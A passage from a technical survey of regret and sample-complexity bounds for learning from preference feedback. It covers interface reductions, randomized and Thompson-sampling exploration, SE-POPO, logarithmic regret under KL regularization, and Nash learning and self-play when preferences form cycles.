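*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to reuse an algorithm that learns from numerical rewards by placing an interface between it and the judges. The interface fixes one baseline trajectory and keeps a set of reward functions that fit the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions nearly agree on the reward gap between that trajectory and the baseline. If they do, it returns the estimated gap without collecting a new label. Otherwise, it has judges compare the two trajectories $m$ times, converts the win rate into a reward gap and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

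The eluder dimension of the reward class limits how many queries the interface has to make. If it queries $d$ trajectories and collects $m$ labels for each, the squared error of each estimated gap is at most of order $\kappa^2/m$. To keep the sum of these squared errors within $\varepsilon^2$, $m$ has to be of order $d\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$, which gives a rough total of $d^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 900,000 labels at $\kappa = 9.5$ and nearly five trillion at $\kappa = 22{,}000$.

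The number of episodes is whatever the reward-based algorithm needs, provided it tolerates small errors in the rewards. This supports the conclusion of Wang and colleagues that learning from preferences requires little or no extra interaction with the environment. Labels are counted separately, and when the reward range is large, the number of labels needed can be much larger than the number of episodes.

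The relevant dimension is that of the reward class with arbitrary constants added, because preference labels depend only on differences in reward. For linear rewards, adding constants changes the dimension little. In general, Wang and colleagues bound the new dimension by order $H d_E^{1.5}/\varepsilon$, where $d_E$ is the dimension of the original class at accuracy $\varepsilon/2$. With $H = d_E = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 3,200, ignoring constant factors, compared with 10 for the original class.

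The reduction also assumes that repeated comparisons give independent labels. A person who sees the same two trajectories a hundred times will probably give the same answer each time, and under the Bradley-Terry model a 100% win rate corresponds to an infinite reward gap. Asking different judges avoids the repetition, but their pooled labels may not fit the model.

### Exploring with random rewards

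LPbRL's uncertainty bonus depends on the features of a whole trajectory and can't be split into a bonus for each step. This rules out dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last step and then works backwards. Wu and Sun, in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023), instead add Gaussian noise to the estimated reward parameter, with more noise in directions that the comparisons cover poorly. The noisy parameter still assigns a reward to each step, so dynamic programming works. The noise also sometimes makes an unexplored policy look best, so the algorithm tries it.

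Their algorithm is for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its regret is of order $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$, which grows faster with $d$ than LPbRL's bound but more slowly with $\kappa$. The 2025 paper's algorithm also explores with random rewards, and its regret has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$. It leaves planning to an oracle, which can be any model-based or model-free method that solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

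Thompson sampling also explores by randomizing. It draws a model from the posterior distribution and follows the best policy for that model. Wu and Sun analyse a version that samples both rewards and transitions. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, instead sample an action-value function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state. The second policy in each comparison is the first policy from the previous episode, so both improve.

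Their regret bound is of order $\kappa H\sqrt{d_{BE}\,T\log\mathcal{N}}$. Here $d_{BE}$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, which applies the eluder idea to errors in Bellman updates, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bracketing number. The function class has to contain the result of every Bellman update and every possible posterior average. The second requirement is a serious limitation, because $T$ labels have $2^T$ possible outcomes, each with its own posterior. Feng and Fu acknowledge that regret can then be proportional to $T$ even for a finite class, although linear classes avoid the problem.

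The theorem is also weaker than its statement suggests. The proof relies on the sampled function and the true one having the same distribution given the data, which holds only on average over problems drawn from the prior. The analysis also assumes that the transitions are available. For the sigmoid, κ is at least 4, not 2 as the paper states, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. Over the stated range of $-H$ to $H$, κ grows like $e^H$.

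### General and kernel-based bounds from 2026

A paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, by Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, proves $\sqrt{T}$ regret for general function classes. Its complexity measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, accounts for two difficulties at once: feedback on whole trajectories, and feedback that only compares. For linear MDPs this dimension is of order $dH$. The regret of their algorithm, RTPQ, is then of order

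$$dH\sqrt{T}\,\max\{H^{3/2},\, \kappa\}.$$

Mao and colleagues write $1/\kappa$ where this formula has κ, and the two agree if their κ is the smallest slope. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, κ is always larger than $H^{3/2}$, the other term in the maximum. If the total reward is at most 1, κ is 5.1, and $H^{3/2}$ is larger when there are three or more steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that preferences are not fundamentally less efficient than numerical rewards, but their bound supports this only when the reward range is small.

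Linear MDPs are restrictive because the number of features they need can grow with the number of states. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) allows rewards and transitions that are smooth functions of the state and action, as measured by a Matérn kernel. Its algorithm, PROSTO, estimates the reward by kernel logistic regression, adds an independent random function to each of two copies of the estimate, and plans one policy for each copy.

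PROSTO learns each step's values from its own estimates for the next step, so its error bounds must hold for every value function it might produce. Approximating all of these to within a small error takes many more functions if they are smooth than if they are linear. The logarithm of the number needed hardly grows with $T$ in the linear case but grows polynomially with a kernel, and Pavlovic and colleagues use strong regularization to limit this growth.

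The resulting rate depends on $p = 1 + 2\nu/m$, where $\nu$ is the smoothness of the kernel and $m$ is the number of state and action coordinates. With $\nu = 2.5$ and five coordinates, $p = 2$ and the regret grows like $T^{0.92}$. Halving the average regret then takes about 4,100 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate. The exponent of $T$ approaches $1/2$ only for very smooth functions.

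The table omits constants and logarithms and uses κ for one over the smallest slope.

| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Regret | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL, known transitions | Linear trajectory rewards | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ | No, it searches all policies |
| LPbRL, unknown transitions | Also $S$ states and $A$ actions | $\kappa d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AdT}$ | No, for the same reason |
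| PbOP | Linear mixture transitions, logistic preferences | $d_P\sqrt{HT} + \kappa d\sqrt{T}$, in preference probability | No, for the same reason |
| Wu and Sun's randomized algorithm | Linear MDP | $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$, without factors of $H$ | Yes |
| Feng and Fu's Thompson sampling | Class closed under Bellman updates and posterior averages, transitions available | $\kappa H\sqrt{d_{BE}\,T\log\mathcal{N}}$ | Only with an approximate posterior, which the theorem doesn't cover |
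| RTPQ | Linear MDP, as a special case | $dH\sqrt{T}\max\{H^{1.5},\kappa\}$ | The abstract claims no running time |
| PROSTO | Matérn kernel for rewards and transitions | $\kappa H^{2.5}\,T^{1-(p-1)^2/(2p(p+1))}$ for large $T$ | Yes, in time polynomial in $T$ |

All of these bounds assume a fixed preference model. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) allows adversarial preferences and obtains regret of order $T^{2/3}$ when the transitions are known. Over a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is ten times as large as $\sqrt{T}$.

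## Sharpening the bounds: large reward gaps and KL regularization

The online bounds so far mostly grow like $\sqrt{T}$ and contain a factor exponential in the reward range $R_{\max}$. Papers from 2025 and 2026 improve on both. Changing which responses the judge compares can replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one. The KL penalty can reduce $\sqrt{T}$ to $\log T$, but only if regret is measured on the regularized objective.

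### Why a weak comparison response wastes labels

XPO compares each new response with one from a fixed reference policy. Suppose the reference response has reward 0 and the learner has found two better ones, with rewards 5 and 6. Judges prefer these to the reference response 99.33% and 99.75% of the time. To tell which is better, the learner has to detect a difference of 0.42 percentage points, and it takes about 4,400 comparisons to put the estimated gap two standard errors above zero. Comparing the two better responses directly takes only about 20 comparisons. With rewards of 10 and 11, the direct method still takes about 20, but going through the reference response takes about 655,000.

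So the exponential factor does not come only from loose proofs, at least while the comparison response stays weak. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an online learner can avoid the factor by improving the comparison policy as it learns. They report that Xie and colleagues had conjectured that it might be unavoidable.

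An offline learner can't use this remedy. If a fixed dataset compares the good responses only with much worse ones, the number of labels needed to rank the good ones grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, runs for $K$ intervals of $T$ rounds each. Within an interval, the second response in every pair comes from a fixed comparison policy $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$, initially the reference policy. At the end of the interval, the mixture of all the policies the learner used becomes the next comparison policy.

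In each round the learner maximizes the DPO log-likelihood plus a bonus,

$$-\mathcal{L}_t(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\, a \sim \pi,\, b \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma\big(r_\pi(x,a) - r_\pi(x,b)\big)\big],$$

where $r_\pi = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. The bonus is the rate at which the policy would beat the comparison policy if its implicit reward were correct. XPO's bonus is optimistic about reward, whereas this one is optimistic about win rates, which the labels measure directly. The analysis of one interval therefore never has to convert probabilities into rewards. Let $w(\pi)$ be a policy's true win rate against $\pi_{\mathrm{sam}}$, and let $\pi^\star$ be the policy with the highest true reward. Up to constants, and with high probability,

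$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[w(\pi^\star) - w(\pi_t)\big] \lesssim \sqrt{dT\log\tfrac{T}{d}\,\log\tfrac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}} + \beta T\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big],$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the preference model. $R_{\max}$ doesn't appear. (The theorem states the reciprocal of the α that its proof needs, which should grow like $\sqrt{T}$. The correction leaves the bound unchanged.)

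To get back to rewards, Chen and colleagues compare the best response $a^\star$, the learner's response $a$ and the comparison response $b$. If $a$ is better than $b$ by at most 1, then

$$r^\star(a^\star) - r^\star(a) \le 20 R_{\max}\big[P(a^\star \succ b) - P(a \succ b)\big].$$

In this case, judges prefer $a$ to $b$ at most 73% of the time. If they prefer $a^\star$ to $b$ at least 80% of the time, or $a$ to $b$ less than 45% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 1/20, and the reward gap is at most $R_{\max}$. Otherwise the rewards of $a^\star$ and $a$ are both within 1.5 of $b$'s reward, where the sigmoid is steep enough to give the inequality directly.

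If the win-rate error is small, a typical response is therefore either nearly optimal or better than the comparison response by more than 1 in reward. Each interval raises the comparison policy's reward by at least 1 until it is within 1 of the best response's reward, which takes at most about $R_{\max}$ intervals. In the last interval, no response can beat the comparison response by more than 1, so the inequality applies to every response.

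To come within ε of the best true reward, SE-POPO needs a number of labels of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms, provided that β shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $\pi^\star$ has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy. The seventh power comes from adding up failures. Each interval can leave a fraction of responses of order $R_{\max}\sqrt{d/T}$ behind, there are $R_{\max}$ intervals, and every failure can cost $R_{\max}$. This makes the error $R_{\max}^3\sqrt{d/T}$, so $T$ has to grow like $R_{\max}^6$, and there are $R_{\max}$ intervals of that length.

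XPO's error bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, so its label requirement contains the square of that:

| Reward range | XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | SE-POPO, $R_{\max}^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 | 130 |
| 5 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ | 10 million |

The table overstates SE-POPO's advantage because XPO's proof gives a loose bound. The example with rewards 5 and 6 suggests that comparing against a fixed weak response multiplies the number of labels needed by something closer to $e^{R_{\max}}$, and $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than that whenever $R_{\max}$ is between 2 and 21. The theorem shows how the number of labels needed grows with $R_{\max}$, but it doesn't establish that SE-POPO needs fewer labels at realistic reward ranges.

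Chen and colleagues assume that the preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the pair. This is harmless for a fixed list of possible responses, since one parameter per pair is enough, whatever the reward range. If the rewards are linear instead, the sigmoid makes the probabilities nonlinear, and Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with an eluder-type coefficient. However, the usual bound on the eluder dimension of logistic preferences is of order $d\kappa^2$, where the link factor $\kappa$ is exponential in $R_{\max}$. For these classes, the guarantee may therefore still depend exponentially on $R_{\max}$ through the dimension.

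### The SE-POPO experiments

Computing the bonus requires fresh samples from the policy during training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the policy's own response and use $\sigma(-\beta\log(\pi(b \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)))$, averaged over comparison responses. Like XPO's term, this lowers the probability of the comparison responses, but the sigmoid levels off, so the objective can't diverge as XPO's can. They prove that the single-interval guarantee still holds when β is small and the optimal policy for every candidate reward has a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

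The tests used a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, three rounds of training, and a reward model as the judge. These are the results after the third round:

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4 | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0 | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3 | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

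On held-out prompts, with the same judge as in training, SE-POPO leads XPO by 0.3 points. The lead on AlpacaEval is larger, but Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval to choose α for both exploration methods. More importantly, the tested version draws both responses from the current policy and has no intervals. The experiments therefore test the new bonus but not the updates to the comparison policy that remove the exponential factor.

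A separate ablation with iterative DPO is closer to the theory. The average reward rose from −3.35 after the second round to −0.02 after the third when both responses came from the latest policy, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 when one of them came from the original model. (The published table swaps the two third-round rewards, which contradicts both the text and the main results.) The win rates against the original model were much closer, at 91% and 89%. One would expect this pattern if comparisons with a weak model stop being informative once the policy nearly always wins.

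### Why the KL penalty squares the error

The regularized objective is flat around its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective very little. To measure the loss, let $g = \hat r - r^\star$ be the error of a fitted reward and $\hat\pi$ the regularized optimum for $\hat r$. For λ between 0 and 1, let $\pi_\lambda$ be the regularized optimum for $r^\star + \lambda g$, so that $\pi_0 = \pi^\star_\beta$ and $\pi_1 = \hat\pi$. For a fixed prompt, $\pi_\lambda$ is proportional to $\pi^\star_\beta\, e^{\lambda g/\beta}$.

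Define $A(\lambda) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}[e^{\lambda g/\beta}]$. Its first derivative is the mean of $g/\beta$ under $\pi_\lambda$, and its second derivative is the variance. The loss in regularized reward is β times the KL divergence of $\hat\pi$ from $\pi^\star_\beta$, and that divergence equals $A'(1) - A(1)$. Integrating by parts gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(g)\,d\lambda,$$

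averaged over prompts. The loss therefore depends on the square of the error. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the variance, so it doesn't matter that preference labels leave this constant undetermined.

In the running example (rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and reference probabilities 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49), suppose the fitted reward for A is 0.1 too high. At β = 0.2, the resulting policy loses 0.0039 in regularized reward. If the fitted reward is 0.01 too high, the loss is about 0.00005.

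Without the penalty, a greedy policy has no such protection. If two responses differ by 0.1 in reward and the fit is wrong by slightly more than that, the policy can pick the worse one and lose the full 0.1.

This turns $\sqrt{T}$ into a logarithm. If the reward error after $t$ rounds is $1/\sqrt{t}$, the errors add up to about $2\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, but their squares add up to only about $\log T$.

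### From root-T to logarithmic regret

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave the first of these analyses for the KL-regularized objective in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume a reward that is linear in $d$ features. In each batch, one policy is the regularized optimum for the current fit, and a second policy, the "enhancer", explores by producing responses whose differences from the first policy's are most informative. The method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the regularized optimum from about $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ dependence is the sample-complexity counterpart of $\sqrt{T}$ regret.

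Their proof starts from the decomposition

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}[g] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta \| \hat\pi).$$

The two policies differ only because of $g$, so the first two terms nearly cancel. When A is overrated by 0.1 in the running example, those terms are 0.083 and 0.075, and the final term removes about half of the remainder. A proof that bounds the first two terms separately, as earlier analyses did, gets 0.16 instead of 0.004.

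Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, keep the cancellation. Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus, and plays the regularized optimum for the sum. With high probability this optimistic reward is nowhere too low, so $g \ge 0$ for every response. Moving from $\pi^\star_\beta$ to $\hat\pi$ then shifts probability towards responses with larger errors, and the average of $g^2$ is highest under $\hat\pi$ itself. The integral is therefore at most

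$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g^2].$$

The learner plays exactly this policy, so its next data come from the responses on which the bound depends. If $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, the regret is of order

$$\frac{d_E \log(|\mathcal{R}|T/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

For linear rewards, both $d_E$ and the logarithm of the effective class size grow like $d\log T$, so the regret is of order $d^2\log^2 T/\beta$. Zhao and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for tasks with $H$ random steps, but this bound has an extra factor of $H^2$ and requires the value class to be closed under Bellman updates.

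The theorem of Zhao and colleagues applies to observed numerical rewards, which they consider more relevant to tasks with checkable answers. They expect the extension to preferences to be routine. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, carry out this extension for Bradley-Terry labels, comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They fix the reward range at 1, which makes the link factor a constant. With a wider range, the squared reward error would again contain κ², so the fast rate doesn't remove the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$.

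For offline data, pessimism reverses this argument. If the fitted reward never overestimates the true reward, then $g \le 0$ and the average of $g^2$ is highest under $\pi^\star_\beta$. The loss is then at most $\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}[g^2]$, so the data only have to cover the regularized optimum. Wu and colleagues credit Qingyue Zhao and colleagues (2025) with an offline guarantee of this kind, in which the number of samples grows like $1/\varepsilon$ under single-policy concentrability.

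The learner can even do without optimism. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reports that *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves logarithmic regret for a learner that always samples from the regularized optimum for its current fit. This is possible because a KL-regularized optimum gives each response at least $e^{-R_{\max}/\beta}$ times its reference probability, so every response that the reference policy can produce eventually enters the data. At $R_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, however, that minimum is about 1/22,000 of the reference probability.

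### Other divergences

Wu and colleagues extend logarithmic regret bounds from the KL divergence to penalties of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]$. The proof requires the optimal policy to give every response a positive probability. This requirement excludes total variation and the pure chi-squared penalty but allows the mixture of chi-squared and KL used in χPO.

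The regret bound gains a factor that measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the reward. If $z$ is the density ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of a response, the relative change in its probability is proportional to $1/(z f''(z))$, and the factor is the largest value this can take. Working it out for their examples gives:

| Penalty | Reaction at density ratio $z$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
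| KL divergence | 1 | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | $1/(1+2z)$ | at most 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $1 + z$ | one plus the largest density ratio |
| KL with the two policies swapped | $z$ | the largest density ratio |

All four have logarithmic regret, but for the last two the constant factor can be as large as one over a rare response's probability under the reference policy. In the running example, that is 100 for response A. Regret in each row is defined by that row's own regularized objective, so a smaller factor doesn't mean a better policy.

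The optimistic algorithm has to compute an uncertainty bonus in every round, which is hard with a neural network. Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that takes its exploration signal from the derivative of $f$, and prove that its suboptimality falls as $1/T$.

### When a logarithm is larger than a square root

Greedy sampling explores passively, like online DPO, which can get stuck for exponentially many rounds in Xie and colleagues' lower-bound example. With β = 0.01, the learner in that example incurs regret of 0.37 per round for 134,000 rounds, or about 50,000 in total. This total stays fixed as $T$ grows, so a logarithmic regret bound $C\log T$ is consistent with it if $C$ is exponential in $R_{\max}/\beta$.

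The next table compares $\sqrt{T}$ with $C\log T$ for a moderate constant and a large one.

| Rounds | $\sqrt{T}$ | $10\log T$ | $1{,}000\log T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | 9,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | 13,800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 | 207 | 20,700 |

At a million rounds, the logarithmic bound is about seven times smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ if $C = 10$, but about fourteen times larger if $C = 1{,}000$. With $C = 1{,}000$, it becomes smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ only after about 390 million rounds. A constant of 1,000 is modest, since $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ is already about 22,000 when $R_{\max} = 2$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

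The optimistic bound of Zhao and colleagues is much better in this respect, because its constant contains $1/\beta$ instead of an exponential. Ignoring logarithms, it improves on a bound of $\sqrt{d_E\log|\mathcal{R}|\,T}$ once $T$ exceeds $d_E\log|\mathcal{R}|/\beta^2$. If $d_E\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is 70, that takes about 1,750 rounds at β = 0.2 and 700,000 at β = 0.01. The practical obstacle is computing a valid bonus for a language model.

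### From regularized reward to true reward

A policy with zero regularized regret can still lose true reward in every round. In the running example at β = 0.2, a learner that plays the regularized optimum from the start has zero regularized regret but an ordinary regret of about 255,000 over a million rounds. The difference between $\sqrt{T}$ and $\log T$ is negligible by comparison.

The earlier bound on the regularized optimum's shortfall in true reward gains one term for a learned policy:

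$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{comp}} \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

Suppose a fast-rate theorem bounds the bracket by $D/(\beta n)$, and let $K_{\mathrm{comp}}$ be the comparator's divergence. The best choice of β is then $\sqrt{D/(K_{\mathrm{comp}}\,n)}$, which makes the total $2\sqrt{D K_{\mathrm{comp}}/n}$. Tuning β for the true reward therefore gives the ordinary $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate, so the fast rates are consistent with the earlier lower bounds of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which concern true reward. If the constant contains $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, the guarantee for the true reward improves only like $1/\log n$, as it does for DPO.

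The conversion is loose when the best response has a clearly higher reward than the others. At β = 0.1, it bounds the regularized optimum's shortfall relative to "always A" by 0.46, but the actual shortfall is 0.002. Once β is well below the reward gap, the probability of the second-best response falls exponentially in the gap divided by β. A fixed, moderately small β can then be good enough, which makes the fast rate a real improvement.

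### Bounded regret when the best response has a clear lead

Kang redefines regret as the shortfall in true reward of the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. The learner still collects comparisons with a randomized, KL-regularized policy. This "temperature-zero regret" suits a developer who uses the reward model to pick one of several candidate answers, but it ignores the quality of the responses shown to judges during training.

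The theorem assumes that the reward class is compact and contains the true reward, and that under every reward in the class, the best response scores higher than all others by at least a fixed margin. Total regret then stays below a constant, however long training runs. For offline data from the reference policy, the expected regret falls like $e^{-cn}$ in the number of labels $n$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of labels proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

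A candidate that ranks the wrong response first has a higher expected loss on the comparisons than the true reward does. Compactness and the margin keep this difference above some fixed positive value. The probability that such a candidate fits $n$ labels best is therefore exponentially small in $n$, and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite.

The margin condition is much stronger than it looks. Two candidate rewards that differ by less than half the margin on every response must agree on the best response. If the parameters of a class can vary continuously, small steps connect any two of its members, so all of them must agree and there is nothing to learn. A linear class that contains the zero reward fails the condition because the zero reward ties every response. However, Kang assumes more than the argument requires. Given compactness, only the true reward needs a margin,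 although the constant then depends on that reward.

The online constant is also enormous for small β. The waiting time in the bound grows like $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after shifting rewards so that their average under the reference policy is zero. In the running example $B$ is at least 1.48, so this factor is at least about 140,000 at β = 1 and $5 \times 10^{25}$ at β = 0.2. The offline bound doesn't contain this factor because all the data come from the reference policy.

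Kang's simulation gave far more favourable results than these constants imply. It used six responses, a uniform reference policy, and a true reward with a margin of at least 0.27 on every prompt. For β between 1/3 and 1, total temperature-zero regret stopped growing after roughly 100 rounds. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than $1/n$. But the reference policy gives each response a probability of one sixth, so the simulation doesn't test the case where the best response is rare.

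## Learning when no reward function fits the preferences

Most of the guarantees so far assume that a hidden reward explains the labels. Pooling preferences from different annotators can break this assumption and even produce a cycle. Learning then requires a different goal, different algorithms and different coverage conditions.

### A cycle and the policy that nobody beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of annotators. Suppose they compare a concise, a thorough and a friendly answer to one prompt. The first group always prefers thorough to concise, the second concise to friendly, and the third friendly to thorough. Each group chooses at random on the other two pairs. If the groups are equally large, a random annotator prefers thorough to concise, concise to friendly, and friendly to thorough, each with probability 2/3.

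No reward function can rank thorough above concise, concise above friendly, and friendly above thorough, so none can fit these preferences under any increasing link function. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels there are. A pairwise preference model can represent this cycle because it takes both responses as input. With unlimited data and a rich enough model class, it recovers the true probabilities for every pair in the data, however often each pair occurs.

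Without a reward, a policy can only be good relative to other policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a judge prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. A *minimax winner* is a policy

$$\pi_{\mathrm{MW}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

A minimax winner is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in the game where two players each submit a policy and try to win the judge's vote. Both players have the same options, so if the policy class contains all mixtures of its members, the minimax theorem implies that the best worst-case win rate is exactly ½, and no policy beats a minimax winner more than half the time.

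To find the minimax winner for the cycle, let $\ell(a,b) = 2P(a \succ b) - 1$ be the margin of response $a$ over response $b$, and let $p(a)$ be the probability that the minimax winner gives response $a$. An opponent who always gives the concise answer loses to thorough and beats friendly. These results cancel if $p(\text{thorough})/p(\text{friendly}) = \ell(\text{concise}, \text{friendly})/\ell(\text{thorough}, \text{concise})$. Applying the same reasoning to the other two opponents shows that each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. All margins are 1/3 here, so the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time.

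Munos and colleagues use this example to argue that equilibria are more stable than reward maximizers. If the first group makes up 30% of annotators and the others 35% each, the concise answer has the highest fitted reward. If the first group makes up 36% and the others 32% each, the thorough answer does. The reward maximizer therefore switches completely from the concise answer to the thorough one, while no probability in the minimax winner changes by more than 6 percentage points. But the KL penalty removes most of this difference in stability. The fitted rewards in the first case differ by at most 0.07, so with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2, the regularized optimum gives the concise answer 39% of the time instead of 100%.

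The *duality gap* replaces suboptimality:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi) = \max_\pi \ell(\pi, \hat\pi) - \min_\pi \ell(\hat\pi, \pi) = 2\max_\pi \ell(\pi, \hat\pi).$$

The gap is zero exactly for minimax winners. With equal groups, "always concise" has a gap of 2/3, because "always thorough" beats it by a margin of 1/3. If a policy has a gap of 0.1, no other policy beats it more than 52.5% of the time.

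### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find a minimax winner by training one policy against itself. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works as follows:

1. In round $t$, score each response by its average margin over responses from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Give these scores to a no-regret learning algorithm, which chooses $\pi_{t+1}$.
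3. After $T$ rounds, return the mixture $\bar\pi$, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random and answers with it.

An algorithm is no-regret if its total score falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, where $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero whatever the scores are. Swamy and colleagues prove their guarantee by showing that two copies of the algorithm, playing against each other from the same starting point, would make identical moves. There is also a shorter argument. Every policy has margin zero against itself, so the learner's own total score is zero, and

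$$T \max_\pi \ell(\pi, \bar\pi) = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(\pi, \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T \ell(\pi_t, \pi_t) \le \mathrm{Reg}(T).$$

The duality gap of $\bar\pi$ is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$.

One no-regret algorithm, Hedge, multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. Its regret with $K$ responses is at most $\sqrt{2T\log K}$, so about 880 rounds are enough to reach a gap of 0.1 with three responses. About 4.3 million rounds are enough when the responses are all texts of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. That is few compared with the number of texts, but each round would have to update the probability of every text using exact win rates. In practice, SPO samples several responses, has a preference model compare them, and uses each response's win rate as its reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

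The guarantee applies to the mixture of all past policies, not to the last one. When preferences form a cycle, the learner may move towards thorough answers, then towards the friendly ones that beat them, and so on without settling. Storing every past policy takes a lot of memory when each is a language model. Swamy and colleagues assume a convex policy class, in which a single policy can replace the mixture, but a fixed neural network may not be able to represent that policy.

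### Convergence of the last policy

Munos and colleagues avoid the mixture by adding a KL penalty for each player. The regularized game has a unique equilibrium $\pi^\star_\beta$. With step size $s_t$, their algorithm, Nash-MD, first pulls the current policy towards the reference policy and then improves it against the result:

$$\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1 - s_t\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,s_t\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \tilde\pi_t(a)\, e^{s_t P(a \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

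With $s_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, the last policy satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

Reaching a divergence of 0.01 takes up to 80,000 updates at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01. A small β may still be necessary, because the definition of the regularized equilibrium only implies that a policy $\pi$ beats it with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If $\pi$ always gives one response, and that response has probability 1% under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, this limit is 96% at β = 0.1 and 55% at β = 0.01.

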